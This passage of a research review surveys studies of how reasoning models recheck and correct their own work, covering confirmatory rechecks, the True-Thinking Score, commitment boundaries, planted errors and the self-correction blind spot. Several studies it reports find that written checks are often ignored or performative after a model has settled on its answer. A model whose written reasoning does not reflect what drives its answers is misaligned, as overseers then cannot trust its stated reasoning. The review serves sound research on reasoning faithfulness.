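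Even so, many of the rechecks were unnecessary. When the program blocked a recheck only if similar ones had rarely found an error, it saved about 8–9% of the tokens, and average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Long and colleagues report a largest saving of 20.3%, but in their results that figure comes from blocking every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500. Selective blocking saved at most 16.8%.

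### What examples of reflection teach

Training on reflective examples can improve a model far more than its own reflection does. Kang and colleagues took successful Qwen3-8B outputs that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth statement. They trained two models that had no special reasoning training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the shortened outputs. Every training set contained 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems.

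The models trained on six-answer examples scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one-answer examples. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and reflection after the first answer accounted for 0.3. When the examples came from DeepSeek-R1 instead, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. Reflection's contribution thus depended on which model produced the examples, but better first answers contributed more in both cases.

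Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples show a model several routes to the same solution, though this experiment does not test that explanation. Yu and colleagues saw a similar result in their small multiplication model. Learning to mark its steps made the model much more accurate, even when the marking was switched off.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tried to teach correction directly, but training on successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting. They used 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both an output that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They trained models on five mixtures of the two kinds, with the share of corrections ranging from none to all. After training, the chance that a wrong stated answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as the share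 of corrections grew.

Reinforcement learning on final answers also did little to improve correction. Kang and colleagues compared two published models with the versions their reinforcement learning started from. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. A model can raise its right-or-wrong score by solving more problems on the first try, so training puts little pressure on it to improve its second look.

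### Errors corrected before the first answer

Counting corrections only from the first stated answer misses errors that a model fixes while working towards that answer, because those fixes just make the first answer more accurate. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, examined the whole chain of reasoning. They used language models to divide 1,260 outputs on mathematics, science and debating questions into short steps and to label how each step relates to earlier ones. On average, each output contained 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of a final answer.

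In some of these local checks, the model explicitly contradicted or corrected an earlier step. Another language model judged 64% of the original steps to be right, compared with 84% of their replacements. The replacements were also more likely to lead to the correct final answer (20% against 5%). This is good evidence that reasoning models correct errors as they go.

The comparison leaves out checks that approved a wrong step, since those produced no correction, so it does not give a hit rate. The 20-point improvement amounts to 56% of the errors in the original steps. This figure is not comparable to the 7–19% for final answers, which is a share of all wrong answers, including those the model left alone. According to the judge, 64% of the steps the models replaced had already been right.

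The models' remarks on their own steps also gave some indication of whether those steps were right. On the mathematics and science questions, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model commented on favorably were right, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it doubted or rejected. A step that the model doubted or rejected was about two and a half times as likely to be wrong as one it commented on favorably.

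Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer and that only 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. Checking must be part of the reason so few errors affected the answer, but a model that tries several approaches and drops most of them will also leave errors behind without detecting them.

### What sets off a recheck

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can recheck correct reasoning because the result differs from the rough guess it formed when it read the question. Researchers can see this guess by making the model answer without reasoning. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 guesses two. When it reasons, it counts three, then keeps rechecking the correct count.

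Dang and colleagues collected 64 guesses per question from each of three models and measured how far the guesses were from the answer the model reached by reasoning. On letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, reasoning was 21–43% longer for the half of the questions with the greater distance. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer regardless of the distance, so the extra reasoning came after that answer and was not due to harder problems.

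When a model's reasoned answer differs from its initial guess, the difference is a useful warning only if the guess is reliable. On the letter-counting questions, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 56% of the time, and its reasoned answers were right 99% of the time. On the AIME problems, the figures were 3% and 77%. When the two conflicted, the guess was usually wrong, so much of the rechecking that followed had no error to correct.

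Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess causes the rechecking by deleting the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's context as soon as the model had stated its first answer. The remaining reasoning became 31–53% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, although the rise on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem out of 30. Without the question, the model also lacks what it needs for a sound check, so the shorter reasoning alone does not prove that the guess caused the rechecking.

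They obtained more direct evidence by changing the model's guess. After training on false statements about the letters in particular words, the model wrote 455 tokens on average when counting those letters, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words. Training on true statements reduced the length from 601 tokens to 412. At least some rechecking therefore depends on what the model expected the answer to be, whether or not its reasoning contains a mistake.

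### Why attempts with more review fail more often

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models attempt each of about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times. For most of the models, attempts with a larger share of text devoted to review were less likely to be right than other attempts at the same question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy.

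This correlation doesn't rule out that review helps. A model has more to review when its attempt has gone wrong, just as a coding agent reruns its tests more often when it is stuck.

Feng and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They took failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, deleted a line of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned, and let the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer 8–14 percentage points more often than when the abandoned part was left in. Evidently, a dead end still influences later reasoning after the model has recognized it. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model another try from an earlier point, since the attempts were chosen because they had failed. Replacing the deleted part with a short summary worked nearly as well in three of four comparisons, so knowing that an approach failed seems to do less harm than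 seeing all of it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied more than a million attempts, mostly by a small model with 1.5 billion parameters at successive stages of reinforcement learning. They looked for places where the model dropped one strategy for another, as in the "aha moments" that some developers had reported. Such shifts occurred in 6.31% of attempts. For the small model, attempts with a shift succeeded 2.57% of the time and attempts without one 16.44%.

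That comparison mixes easy and hard tasks. The small model shifted strategy most often on sliding-block puzzles, one of the three kinds of task, and it almost never solved them. On mathematics alone, it succeeded in 14.4% of attempts with a shift and 32.7% of those without, and the difference shrank to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem. On crossword clues, the raw success rate was higher with a shift, at 20.1% against 9.6%. As with the correlation with review, the remaining difference in mathematics may arise because a model changes strategy when its first one is failing.

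In the same study, a forced second look, in which the model ran again with an added instruction to reconsider, raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The counts imply that about 23% of the wrong answers became right and about 23% of the right answers became wrong. The model gained because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At these rates, a model that got 80% right at first would lose nearly 14 percentage points.

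On crosswords, the second run corrected 7% of the wrong answers and lost 62% of the right ones. Accuracy barely changed because so few answers had been right in the first place. Since the second run lost most of the right answers, it looks more like a new attempt than a check. In mathematics the instruction clearly helped, though some of that gain may also come from new attempts.

### When the model knows that something is wrong

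A low correction rate can mean that a model misses its errors or that it notices them and cannot repair them. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested models without requiring them to notice their own errors. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose items have a tempting wrong answer. The models invented new questions in one version of the task and looked for suitable existing riddles in the other. Both versions forbade copying from the published tests.

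Three of the eight models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged all the questions. When a question failed, the model that had written it explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, so the second attempt repaired about 27% of the failures. The repair rate was 13% for invented questions and 44% for existing riddles. The models could not spoil questions that had passed, because those stayed as they were. The early experiments that used known answers to decide when to stop had a similar safeguard.

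When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85% of cases. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and falsely wrote that the riddle was not part of the test. After reflecting on the failure, it proposed the riddle again with the same justification.

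Models marketed for reasoning improved no more than the others. A plain retry, in which the model replaced the failed question without advice, did about as well as two of the three forms of self-written advice. Only advice that explained the failure did better than a plain retry, and its advantage was not reliable in six of the eight models. Much of the improvement came from having another try, though the exact rates are uncertain because human readers agreed only moderately with the judges.

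## Does the written check influence the answer?

A model can write a correct check and then answer as if the check were not there. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the smallest possible average of four distinct positive even integers. The model correctly answered 5, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its reasoning included a check that began "Wait, no, but". The researchers then altered numbers in the steps before the check, left the check unchanged, and asked for the answer again. The model answered 6, which matched the altered steps, even though the correct check came after them.

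A written check can fail to influence the answer because a language model computes its answer from the question and everything it has written, and it can give the check little weight. It can also work out part of an answer internally without writing it down. Reading the text is therefore a poor guide to which steps matter. Lee and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B's access to earlier steps in its solutions to competition mathematics problems to measure how much each later step depended on each earlier one. These measurements were no better than picking the nearest steps at predicting which steps appeared to build on or check one another.

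### How the True-Thinking Score works

Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and measure its influence on the answer. They cut the reasoning off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to its original answer, meaning the one it reached after its full reasoning. They do this four times:

- A: the earlier steps and the step itself are intact.
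- B: the earlier steps are intact, but the step is altered.
- C: the earlier steps are altered, but the step is intact.
- D: the earlier steps and the step are both altered.

They alter a step by shifting its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. In the earlier steps, they change only numbers.

Comparing A with B shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier work is sound. Comparing C with D shows whether the step can lead the model to its original answer when the earlier work no longer does. The score is the average size of the two effects:

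True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|A − B| + |C − D|)

The probabilities in this table are invented, and the original answer is right in every row.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential calculation | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Check that the model uses | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.335 |
| Check that the model ignores | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Check on a question the model can answer without written work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

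Altering the check that the model uses barely matters when the earlier steps are sound, because those steps already lead to the answer. Many earlier methods made only this comparison, which would make the check appear to have no influence. When the earlier steps are altered, however, leaving the check intact raises the probability of that answer from 0.10 to 0.75, so the check scores about the same as an essential calculation.

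The two checks in the bottom rows both score zero, for different reasons. In the ignored case, the model disregards the check and follows the altered work to a wrong answer, and C is 0.10. On the easy question, the check is redundant because the model gets the right answer whatever the written work contains, and C is 0.95. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for its own measure of influence, where a step may add nothing because it is empty or because the answer was already certain.

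Zhao and colleagues' scoring method puts checks that span several sentences at a disadvantage. When they score the last sentence of such a check after altered work, they have also altered its earlier sentences, so the model sees only a fragment of the original check. A high score also doesn't prove that a check is good. The formula uses only the size of each effect, so a step that leads the model away from a right answer can score as high as one that leads the model to it.

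### Many steps have almost no influence

In the 2026 revision of the paper, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps. A score that low means that the two effects add up to at most one percentage point.

These shares cover every kind of step, including calculations, restatements and definitions of variables. Zhao and colleagues also give figures for checks alone, from smaller and older models. About 12% of the checks by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron. The remaining checks may not have mattered much either. On AIME competition problems, the Qwen model's average step scored about 0.03, and only 2.3% of its steps scored above 0.7.

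Before one of the low-scoring checks, the model had calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote that it would compute this more accurately, used more decimal places, and got 4.14 again.

Researchers disagree about whether written steps matter more on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread of low scores on AIME and on easier problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems did so less often. Both findings can be true if a long solution has one consequential step among hundreds that don't affect the answer.

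### A check that passes should change nothing

The octagon's side was already right, so even a perfect check would have left the answer at 4.14. The main objection to treating low influence as a sign of ritual is that a real check also leaves correct work unchanged. The same objection applied to the high share of confirmatory rechecks. Wrong work is the decisive test, because only a real check changes the answer there.

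Labels can hide whether a recheck confirmed a right result or reaffirmed a wrong one. Long and colleagues had their labeling model put both kinds in a single class, "Unsuccessful Correctness Repair Action".

The True-Thinking Score partly answers the objection, because half of it comes from placing the check after altered work. A check that the model relies on only when the earlier work is wrong would still score well, like the one in the table. A score near zero must therefore have another cause, such as the check being redundant or the model ignoring it. Zhao and colleagues report that for the low-scoring checks, altering the earlier steps could always turn a right answer into a wrong one with the check still in place. This suggests the model was ignoring those checks, since a model that didn't need the written work would have kept its right answer.

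The experiment still differs from ordinary use in two ways. The model wrote each check after sound work, so the test shows whether it uses an existing correct check, not whether it would write one after making a mistake. The model also has to answer immediately. If it could continue writing, it might notice that the check contradicts the earlier steps.

### Making the model use an ignored check

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model use these checks by changing its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each word it reads. They averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. In a technique called steering, they added the difference to the hidden states of every word in an ignored check.

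They applied steering to cases where the model's work had been altered and it gave a wrong answer despite a correct check, so accuracy without steering was zero by design. Steering restored the right answer in about half of these cases. That figure comes from the layer where steering worked best, so it may be somewhat too high. The result is still good evidence that many of the checks contained information the model could have used but didn't.

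But steering makes a model rely more on a step whether the step is right or wrong, so it does not make the model better at judging its work. In another test, the model kept its right answer after reading a step with altered numbers. When Zhao and colleagues steered it toward using that step, it switched to a wrong answer in 14–60% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. Random changes of the same size did this in only 2–22% of cases.

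### Steps selected because little changed

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that much of a model's written reasoning comes after it has internally settled on its answer. They used the model's hidden states to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer after each step, and counted it as committed to that answer if the estimate was above 0.3.

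Li and colleagues then examined 1,704 steps from 314 attempts, in which the model seemed to be writing without changing its answer. The committed answer did not change during any of these steps, and in 90.1% of them the probability moved by less than 0.001. They conclude that the steps were empty continuation, because real verification would have changed at least some answers.

But the researchers had selected only steps in which the probability of the correct answer moved by less than 0.02. A step in which a check repaired an error and raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would have been excluded. If the correct answer starts with a probability of at least 0.52, a change of less than 0.02 also leaves it above 0.5, so it remains the most likely answer. The probability was above 0.8 in two-thirds of the steps. The selection therefore nearly guarantees the result, although a less certain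 answer could have been overtaken.

The selection also left out most of the rechecks relevant to this question. A step qualified only if the hidden states and the text differed on whether the model had reached the correct answer. In these attempts the hidden states already favored that answer, so the mismatch ended once the text stated it, and later rechecks did not qualify. Some of the selected steps were ordinary work, such as calculating the average speeds of five runners to find the fastest. The model had favored the right runner from the first step, so even a careful check would have had no wrong answer to correct.

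Li and colleagues changed the text itself in two further experiments. In 1,733 attempts, they replaced one of the selected steps with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the model made little use of the selected steps. The exception was one set of logic problems, where replacing a selected step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

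They also cut the reasoning off at the selected step where the model gave the correct answer the highest probability, then asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but choosing the step this way favors that result. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points overall, and there was none on the MATH-500 problems. Neither experiment shows how the steps affect the answer when the model is heading for a wrong one.

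### Rechecks after the answer has settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. The models' confidence in their answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Both kept writing after that, often expressing doubt and rechecking, but their confidence in the answer hardly changed.

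Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave high probability to a different answer and later abandoned it. The boundary marks the point where the model settles on its final answer, so a recheck that overturns an earlier answer will normally come before it. Rechecks after the boundary therefore change little partly because of how the boundary is defined. The same caveat applies to the steps that Li and colleagues selected.

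Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME solutions. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. In the second case, however, they had also removed everything after the boundary, so no later recheck could have repaired the damage. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

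Evidence from larger models suggests that written doubt often accompanies real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their hidden states. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes' predictions shifted strongly. If such passages were only a learned writing pattern, they should also appear often in responses where the predictions stayed stable. The results were mixed on whether the written and internal changes occur at the same step, so the passages may reflect uncertainty without resolving it.

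### What happens when the work is wrong

A more direct test is to give the model work that contains an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its written solution, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer or recover, either by pointing out the mistake or by silently continuing as if the step had not been altered.

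The table shows how often each model followed the error. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice knowledge questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning puzzles.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama relied more on the written steps when the task was harder for them, and so they followed more errors. The kind of alteration does not explain this, because when Jia and Mu changed numbers in both cases, Gemma followed 3.9% of errors in grade-school problems and 64.5% in harder arithmetic. The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because human readers found that the scoring had counted some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they put the rate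 at 24% instead of 44%, still higher than on the other two sets.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model's outputs, followed far fewer errors. Training in reasoning may have made it better at recovering from them. However, Jia and Mu altered the explanation that this model writes after its main reasoning, when it has already worked out the answer once, and that may account for part of the low rate.

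Recovery does not require a written check. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort Gemma's recoveries into silent ones and ones that pointed out the mistake. The silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how the sorting model's instructions were worded. Human readers agreed best with the labels from the instructions that gave 89.2%, so most recoveries were probably silent. Models also recover from their own errors, not only planted ones. In the reasoning that Lee and colleagues analyzed, when an error fed into a stated answer, that answer was right roughly three times in ten.

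Li and colleagues tested the effect of a written check more directly by adding the words "Wait, let me verify each step" after the reasoning and letting the model revise its work. Each test used 40 questions. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on one set of logic puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on another set. On four-option science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 40%. Guessing would have given about 25%, so the grading program may have been unable to read many of the original answers.

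The added pass clearly influenced the answers, improving some and worsening others, but it also gave the model another attempt, which could explain the changes. Similarly, in Jia and Mu's experiment, a model that wrote "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" might have corrected its error without writing that sentence. To find out whether the sentence made the difference, researchers would have to remove it and let the model continue.

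## Why do models miss errors of their own that they can catch elsewhere?

A model that follows an error to a wrong answer may lack the knowledge to recognize the error, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. In the first case the model needs further training or outside help, such as a program it can run, while in the second it may only need a different prompt. A failed check looks the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by showing the model the same error somewhere else and seeing whether it catches it.

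### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as coming from the user or the model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these labels to present the same error in two ways. In the internal version, the user asks a question, Tsui inserts a wrong answer at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. In the external version, the user's message contains both the question and the same wrong answer. One model ended its turn without correcting the error when its own turn gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but it replied that the answer is 2 when the same sentence was in the user's message.

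Tsui counted how often a model still reached the right answer and defined the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the internal error / accuracy with the external error)

On a set of trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message (external) and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own output (internal). Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Dividing by the external accuracy keeps the measure from counting errors that the model lacks the knowledge to correct. For example, a model that scores 20% with external errors and 10% with internal ones has a blind spot of 50%, although it misses 80% of the errors even when the user presents them.

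There are three sets of problems. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or swapped. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems, each with a reasoning mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes by language models, though not necessarily by the model under test. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 open models without special reasoning training. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the internal error.

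| Problem set | External error | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of internal errors, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found some self-correction of planted errors in every model it tested. Two large models without reasoning training recovered about as often as the reasoning model QwQ on one set of mathematics problems.

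The two versions differ in more than the label. A model that receives a message has to write a reply, but a model whose own turn already contains a complete answer can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the turn's position.

### Why the knowledge goes unused

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models mostly contain polished answers, in which nobody makes a mistake and then corrects it. In five such collections, the median example had none of the words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait", "But" or "However". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models write much longer texts, which must explain part of the difference.

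Training on such text reduces the blind spot. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Its accuracy on word problems with internal errors rose from 2% to 36%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic. Some of the reduction came from a drop in accuracy on word problems with external errors, from 65% to 56%. If that accuracy had stayed at 65%, the blind spot on word problems would have fallen from 97% to 44% instead of 35%.

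Adding "Wait" required no training and reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the 14 models. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" keeps the model from stopping, and in ordinary text it often comes before an objection. However, every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't measure how often models object to right answers after "Wait". They might sometimes do so, and a similar phrase lowered one model's accuracy in tests by Li and colleagues.

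Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the average hidden states for external errors from those for internal ones gave a direction that tracks the speaker's role. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward the external side raised its accuracy on word problems from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the role label suppresses some corrections, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since accuracy with external errors was 65%. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work mainly in another way.

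Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, argue that whether a model corrects a claim depends more on the label showing where the claim came from than on its wording. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, kept the cases in which the model failed to reject it, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they first repeated the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each, the repetition significantly increased explicit rejections, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

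Repeating a claim also shows the model where to look. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 17% of cases when asked for an audit. Repeating the claim between neutral markers raised this to as much as 40%, and labeling it as a memory raised it to 70%, so both the location and the label helped. In practice, someone would first have to know which claim to repeat.

The extra rejections hardly changed the final answers. The models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, much like the silent recoveries Jia and Mu observed. A model that doesn't object to an error can therefore seem less able to correct itself than it is. The label did affect answers in a separate test. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but one from another source at most 3.3% of the time.

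A user's message without "Wait" did at least as well as one with it in ten of the 12 combinations. But Chen, Su and colleagues put "Wait" in the user's message, where the label had already changed, while Tsui put it in the model's own turn, where it was the only change. The two results are compatible if either the changed label or "Wait" is enough to prompt a correction.

### Errors the models really made

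Moving an error into a user's message helps far less when the model made the error itself. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then gave each one back to the model that made it as part of a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3–10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

Individual models overcame a much larger share of planted errors than of their own. Qwen2.5-7B overcame 90% of planted errors in the word problems but only 6% of its own mistakes on a collection of mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65% and 10%. The collection includes some very hard problems, but leaving out its two hardest sources raised the rate of recovery from their own mistakes to only about 12% for both models.

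The blind-spot formula cannot be used here because Tsui selected mistakes that the models had not corrected, which makes internal accuracy zero and the blind spot 100% by definition. Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models were capable of catching. But some of these recoveries may be fresh attempts that happened to succeed without the model identifying the error.

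Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made. A model's own mistakes come from the same knowledge and habits it uses to check its work, and it may already have corrected the obvious ones. A wrong argument that convinces the model is likely to convince it in a user's message too. Similarly, a coding agent that misunderstands a bug report can carry the misunderstanding into both the fix and the test. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how strongly a label can suppress the correction of recognizable errors, but not how many everyday errors would disappear if the label changed.

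With recovery rates this low, a few false alarms can also erase the benefit of a review. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong and a review corrects 4.3–10.8% of them, accuracy rises by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Changing 1.1–2.7% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in small reasoning models. They inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In 55–78% of all attempts at grade-school problems, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. This was rare without planted errors. Their figures imply that when the models reached a wrong result on their own, the final answer was right only 7–11% of the time on the same kind of problem, and 0–9% on harder ones. Models'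 own mistakes are concentrated on problems they find difficult, so these mistakes differ from planted ones in more than their origin.

Training on planted errors doesn't necessarily close the gap. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple artificial tasks. When a model caught one of its own errors, it often repeated the same mistake in the correction. Tsui instead trained on traces from a reasoning model, but measured the 76.0% reduction on errors placed in the model's turn. That reduction therefore does not show that the model became better at catching errors it made itself.

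More capable models may not correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6–1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that this is because stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to correct.

### Moving the review to a fresh session

If a model is too ready to accept text from its own turn, copying the finished work into a new conversation might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total, and the same model reviewed the work in four ways, three times each.

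A second review in the original session controlled for the benefit of looking again. In another control, a new session received the original request along with the work. The F1 score in the table combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
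| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). Its small advantage over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the errors. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

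Song originally reported, based on the first run alone, that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. The updated analysis uses every run except one from the original session, which Song excluded because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The advantage over a single review is not significant, but it would have been if Song had kept that run.

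Language also complicates the comparison, because the model reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some valid English findings. It also counted reports of real but unplanted defects as false alarms.

The errors were inserted in separate sessions after the work was written, so the experiment does not test whether a fresh session helps a model catch mistakes it made while writing. Tsui's results for such mistakes suggest the benefit would be small.

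Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), compared which errors each review found. Of the errors that Claude found in either a fresh or an original session, it found about 60% in both. The overlap between two sessions of the same kind was about the same, so changing the session did not clearly change which errors Claude could recognize. Claude's overlap with GPT-5.4 was lower, at 46%. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Neither model found the remaining 65 of the 150 errors, even though each saw the work in a fresh session.

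### What changes in reasoning models

The large blind spot was found mainly in models that answer without extended reasoning. Reasoning models had little or none in Tsui's tests, and some did slightly better with internal errors than with external ones. The clearest example is Qwen3-14B, which can run in either mode. Averaged over the three problem sets, it reached the right answer despite an internal error 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 86.8%. The model therefore had the knowledge in both modes but seldom used it with reasoning off unless "Wait" was added. In a small test by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim every time, whatever its label.

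Reasoning models can still fail to correct an error they can identify when the error is a whole line of thought. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. When asked to judge a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question, most of the models identified it as unrelated. When their own reasoning began with the same passage, they tended to continue with the unrelated question. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones at recovering from a short passage like this.

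The models had more trouble with passages that addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer. They were worse at judging these passages than at solving the questions from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after such a passage improved accuracy considerably, but accuracy stayed well below the from-scratch level. A wrong argument can therefore mislead a model that could solve the problem without it.

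Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after stating an answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, but only by changing their format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

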